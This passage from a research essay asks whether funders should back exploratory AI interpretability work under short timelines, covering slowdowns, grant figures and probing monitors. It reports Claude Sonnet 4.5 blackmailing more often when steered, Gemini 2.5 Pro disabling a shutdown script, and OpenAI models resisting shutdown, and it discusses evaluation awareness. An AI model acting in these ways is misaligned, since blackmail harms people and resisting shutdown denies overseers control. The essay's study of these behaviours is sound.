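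But if AI can automate research by then, it might make the same finding in a few weeks, so making the finding today would add little to what people could do after the deadline. A late tool would also be worthless if people had already lost control. The quarter could therefore be much too high or too low, depending on what the deadline is.

The model also leaves out what people learn from exploratory work. Someone who spends a year investigating a neural network's activations might find nothing useful but be able to build a monitor for a company the following year.

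Older findings also have a head start. A finding published in December 2021 with a lag like that of probing would come into use in March 2031, in time for the five-year deadline, while an identical finding published today would miss it. Time alone doesn't turn a finding into a tool, as influence functions show, but someone can try an old finding on a current problem without having to discover it first. The half-year applied project could be this kind of work, in which case some of its value comes from earlier exploratory research.

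### What would a slowdown buy?

Slowing AI development would increase D. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slowing capability improvements so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

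Six weeks is about a quarter of a half-year project, 5% of the steering lag and just over 1% of the probing lag. A six-week delay matters more in a commercial race, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. But delaying one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous AI by less than that, because other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimates a median delay of two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

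Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes a waiting period before companies can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

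In the worked example, the steering-like finding misses the two-year deadline by four months. A waiting period might therefore be just long enough if the deadline is the automation of white-collar work, but is probably too short if it is the automation of AI research. The probe-like finding misses the five-year deadline by more than four years.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Companies and governments are also not ready to coordinate a long slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support the development of these tools.

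A short delay could still help if companies use it to move people into safety work. Giving 100 safety researchers six more weeks adds about 11.5 researcher-years of work, while moving 50 other researchers to safety for a year adds 50 researcher-years.

A slowdown could also delay the problem that a finding would help solve. If AI progressed at half its current speed, a deadline five years away would move to ten years away. But if the finding couldn't be used until models became more capable, as happened with probing, a six-year wait would become 12 years, and the finding would still be too late. A finding about a danger that current models already pose could avoid that wait. If turning it into a tool took three years, the tool would miss a two-year deadline at the current speed, but at half speed the deadline would be four years away and the tool would be ready a year early.

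## Should funders still back exploratory work if timelines are short?

Funders should still pay for exploratory work if timelines are short, but most of it should use current models and be checked within weeks or months. Turning existing findings into tools should come first, because it is most likely to finish in time. A smaller share could go to research with no foreseeable use, since safety funding has grown so fast that the best applied projects may not need all of it.

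### A two-week limit on curiosity

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its research to become useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that does so within two to five. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team advises researchers to pick a stepping stone towards making very capable AI safe, then find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

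Researchers may also start from curiosity, but they should set a time limit. The team itself tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time is up, researchers look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they can extend the exploration once, for another fixed period, and should then move on. The simplest acceptable check is to correctly predict the effect of a particular change.

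Short time limits let researchers try more ideas. Suppose a two-week exploration has a 3% chance of producing something useful. A researcher who completes 25 of them in a year has a 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%, chance of at least one success. Spending the whole year on one idea would be better only if that idea had more than a 53% chance of working, and few researchers can be that confident at the start. But some good ideas show no results for six months, and a strict two-week limit would end work on all of them.

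All five findings with detailed histories could probably have passed the simplest check. Turner and colleagues, for example, could predict that adding the "Love" direction would change GPT-2's replies. Three of the five still have no documented use, so the check is better at catching false findings than useless ones. A stricter rule, that researchers must also name a safety problem their work would help solve, might have stopped work on probing in 2016, when no chatbot needed a monitor. But the DeepMind team's advice is for the present, and the team argues that current models finally show enough worrying behaviour to give researchers such problems to work on.

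The team concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some researchers should keep doing it, though its members disagree about how much. They argue for more practical work because they think many researchers find basic science more appealing, so the field probably does too much of it already. That is plausible, but the team gives no figures for how many researchers do each kind of work.

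Jack Lindsey, whose team of five at Anthropic did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts less weight on measurable tasks. The DeepMind team says his group explores freely and finds such tasks useful mainly for validation at the end. The steering work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, it blackmailed people more often. A numerical target could have spoiled this experiment, because if the researchers had tuned the vectors to produce more misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour would have been meaningless.

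Another of Lindsey's projects began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. Two periods of two weeks might not have been enough to find it.

The DeepMind team attributes this success partly to good judgement and partly to being among the first to look inside new models, where there is plenty to find. It doubts that many other researchers have the same reasons to relax the limits. A funder would also have trouble reproducing those conditions, because a grant does not give researchers access to Claude's activations.

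### Could Newton have filled in the form?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this kind of planning steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Considering only plans that might work within ten years, he said, would have made things worse. Ngo wants more research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence, and worries that engineering fixes reduce risk only if we get lucky.

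Ngo later clarified that the harshest part of the comment was about other areas of AI safety, such as evaluations and forecasting. He considers interpretability one of only two areas that seem robustly good.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of very capable AI, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so people who think incremental work can succeed should lean towards it. Shah also disagreed that such work is too modest to matter, because methods like monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe.

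The history of probing partly supports both of them. Nobody in 2016 could have planned a monitor for million-token messages to a chatbot, but the last three years before live use were mostly incremental engineering. If only two years remain, there is time for that engineering but probably not for another wait as long as the one that came before it. Newton's example is also a poor guide to a funder's odds, because people remember the theories that succeeded and forget most of the others.

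Exploratory research can also produce results that a safety funder doesn't want. Potts defends interpretability by listing improvements it has led to, including Zeiler and Fergus's better image classifier, new designs for language models and better vision models. Most of these improvements made AI more capable rather than safer.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different complaint about practical interpretability. It argues that researchers who look inside models take on extra work and then have to compete with simpler methods that avoid it, and that projects survive if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The paper's example is the natural language autoencoder, which can invent details and does not reveal which part of the activation led to which words.

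Probes survived this competition because they need so little computation and didn't have to explain the model to be useful. The complaint is more serious for projects meant to produce explanations, but a funder can test those too. For instance, a team succeeds at the hidden-goal task only by finding out something true about the model.

### Problems that ordinary training can't fix

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, suggests choosing problems by asking what prevents ordinary training from solving them. If developers can easily produce and recognise a bad behaviour, they can usually train the model not to do it. Methods for examining the model's internals are more promising when people can't tell whether the model is behaving well, or can't collect the data that would correct it.

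X-ray classifiers can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and collecting better data to fix this might mean moving sick patients. Marks and colleagues studied a similar flaw in a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The researchers identified and removed the gender-related concepts the classifier was using, which made it accurate without any biographies of male nurses in the training data.

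Suppressing evaluation awareness fits Marks's criteria well, because it is hard to write a test that a capable model will mistake for real life. Live probes fit less well, because people can recognise many requests for help with cyber-attacks from the text alone, and the main advantage of Google's probes was their low cost. A funder using these criteria would therefore need to add low cost as a criterion, or would miss one of the two documented successes.

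Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think funders have already given too much to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. So much compression must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns so far as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend scaling the research down.

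They make an exception for representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and includes steering. That exception looked justified four months later, when Anthropic published its Sonnet 4.5 audit. But their evidence that other methods have failed is weaker than they suggest. They say saliency maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's layers, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of the plain gradient. They also point out that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. But that baseline was a linear probe, which also came from exploratory research, and Google reported using probes on live traffic eight months later.

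*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues more mildly that interpretability is likely to have serious limits but should remain one safeguard among several, even if it helps only with systems that come before superintelligence. Those earlier systems are the first concern for a funder with a short deadline.

### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

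The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists these sums for four funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Total | $490 million | $1.7 billion |

The total would be about three and a half times as large in 2026 as in 2025, though it may count some money twice because funders sometimes give to one another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own, perhaps because it includes more kinds of grant. None of these figures show how much went to exploratory research.

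Few people decide how to spend this money. The bulletin lists 70 full-time staff at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation, or about $14 million, $27 million and $125 million per person in 2026, respectively. Judging an exploratory proposal takes time and expertise, so small teams may prefer large grants with obvious goals.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for its first round. The 60 funded projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each.

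AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to go beyond incremental improvements, which favours exploration, but they must also promise tangible outputs, explain how the work will have an impact and set out a timeline. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. This arrangement would be awkward for someone who expects to abandon most ideas after two weeks, unless the agreement counts a well-documented failure as a milestone.

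AISI does fund some fairly basic research. One project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, tests a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The researchers hope this will make it easier to predict what a model learns, and eventually to steer training towards safer models. AISI had planned to open another funding round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

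Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, invited proposals in 2026 for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two tiers of grants, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. A three-year project that began at the end of 2026 would finish in time for a five-year deadline but not a two-year one, and any finding would still need to be turned into a tool.

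Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* made it easier for people with an untested idea to apply. In early 2025 it offered roughly $40 million over five months for anything from access to commercial models to the launch of a new organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word form and could choose from 21 research areas, including alternatives to adversarial training.

AI companies support outside research on a smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Recent grants include tests of AI agents' ability to carry out cyber-attacks and a study of how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. This work measures known risks more than it explores. OpenAI also contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. The companies probably do more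 through their own researchers, and these sums don't include those researchers' time or access to models.

### Old findings, better tests and access

Probing is the best argument for paying people to turn old findings into tools. Smith and colleagues discovered by chance that probes were good at detecting harmful requests, and probes were in live use within ten months. A funder could pay small teams to try other well-known methods on current safety problems. Years of such work may not produce a tool that anyone relies on, as influence functions show. Funders could limit their losses by setting a fixed budget and naming a simpler method that the tool must beat.

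The histories of saliency maps and sparse autoencoders suggest that funders should also pay for tests and baselines, because both methods became popular before anyone had tested them properly. A baseline can take very little effort. In one DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this fix.

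Adversarial examples show the limit of this option, because excellent tests have not led to any documented use of the image defences. Tests are most valuable for identifying a weak method early, so that people can stop working on it and move to something else.

The evidence is mixed on whether access to the most advanced models helps turn findings into usable tools faster. Working with Anthropic employees helped the outside researchers behind activation oracles get their method into an audit within months. But access did not make influence functions useful, and steering began on open models.

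Access to a model's activations probably matters most for the last step, and money alone can't buy it. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for commercial models, but such credits normally let researchers send prompts, not read or change activations. Funders backed by AI companies, such as the Alignment Project, could ask those companies for supervised access to activations as part of their contribution.

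### Which models should people explore?

The DeepMind team recommends exploring current models, especially those that reason at length or have already misbehaved. It holds work on tiny models, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, to a higher standard, because their quirks may not appear in advanced ones. The steering audit supports this advice because hardly anyone had observed evaluation awareness before 2025.

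The origins of steering are evidence against funding only work on the latest models. A funder with that policy in 2023 would have turned down Turner and colleagues, who developed the method on a small maze-solving network and a version of GPT-2 that was already four years old. The technique of adding a direction to the activations carried over to later models, even though facts about GPT-2 did not.

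Small models are a reasonable place to invent a method, provided that researchers soon try it on a larger one. But money for studying how models behave, such as whether they hide their motives or notice that they are being tested, is better spent on current models, because an old model may not do either.

### How much to keep for long bets

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for a much longer project to understand neural networks completely. Gao compares this to struggling to find a software fault from printed output, then switching to a debugger, which lets an engineer watch the program run step by step. Such understanding might also still apply if developers change how they build AI, whereas a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

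Researchers have made some progress in explaining model behaviour. In 2022 they traced a simple behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they had to train special models that were easier to interpret, and Gao's next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures that Gao knows of.

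One commenter doubted that anyone could completely understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Another defended the project, saying it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI. That might be worth funding if the deadline is 14 years away, but it would be no use if the deadline is in two years.

Older arguments about timing also favour practical work when a danger is close. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 that direct work on a risk is usually most useful shortly before it arrives, because people can see more clearly what they face, while training researchers and building a field are better done early. Owen Cotton-Barratt added in 2015 that funders should give extra weight to the possibility that a risk comes soon, because if it comes later, more people will have had time to work on it and each contribution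 made now will matter less.

In the three-deadline example from the previous section, a finding that took as long as probing to become a usable tool could meet only the 14-year deadline, though it could do so even if the research started four years and nine months from now. A funder could therefore spend the next few years on faster projects, see whether very capable AI arrives, and pay for the slower work afterwards. But exploratory researchers may leave the field in the meantime, and work on findings that build on one another can't all start late.

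The best reason to keep funding some exploratory work that may take years is that probing took a long time but became a useful tool. Sparse autoencoders are a reason to limit that funding, because they attracted a lot of investment and then performed worse than simple probes.

The growth in funding makes it easier to justify spending a small share on exploratory work. In the timing example, a probe-like finding had to be worth more than three times as much as an applied project. Funders pay for the best applied projects first, so extra money goes to weaker ones. If the next project is worth only a third as much as the best ones, the probe-like finding would only have to be worth more than one of the best. A tenth of the $1.7 billion expected in 2026 would be $170 million, about as much as Coefficient Giving's entire commitment to this area in 2024. A shortage of researchers may be the bigger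 obstacle, because anyone who spends three years on exploratory work is unavailable to build monitors during that time.

### Could AI do the exploring later?

If AI will soon do research much faster than people, funders could leave most exploration to it. As a first step, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants that specialise in understanding other models. In one design, part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions using only that list, so people can inspect the concepts behind an answer. Developers could improve the assistant by giving it more data and computation, without waiting for new ideas.

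Google's automated search for probe designs did about as well as specialists, which supports this option. But people had chosen the problem and had to keep correcting the scoring. People also made all five findings, which date from 2013 to 2023, so the findings provide no evidence about how well AI would choose what to explore.

Waiting for AI to take over exploration also leaves little room for error. If the deadline is the automation of AI research, AI could do this work only at about the time the tools are needed. Companies would then have to use some of the new capacity for safety instead of building the next model. They would also need tests that distinguish good findings from convincing mistakes, and researchers used saliency maps for a long time without such tests. Funders could pay to develop these tests now, using models with known hidden goals or planted faults, so that they are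 ready when AI begins to produce findings faster than people can check them.
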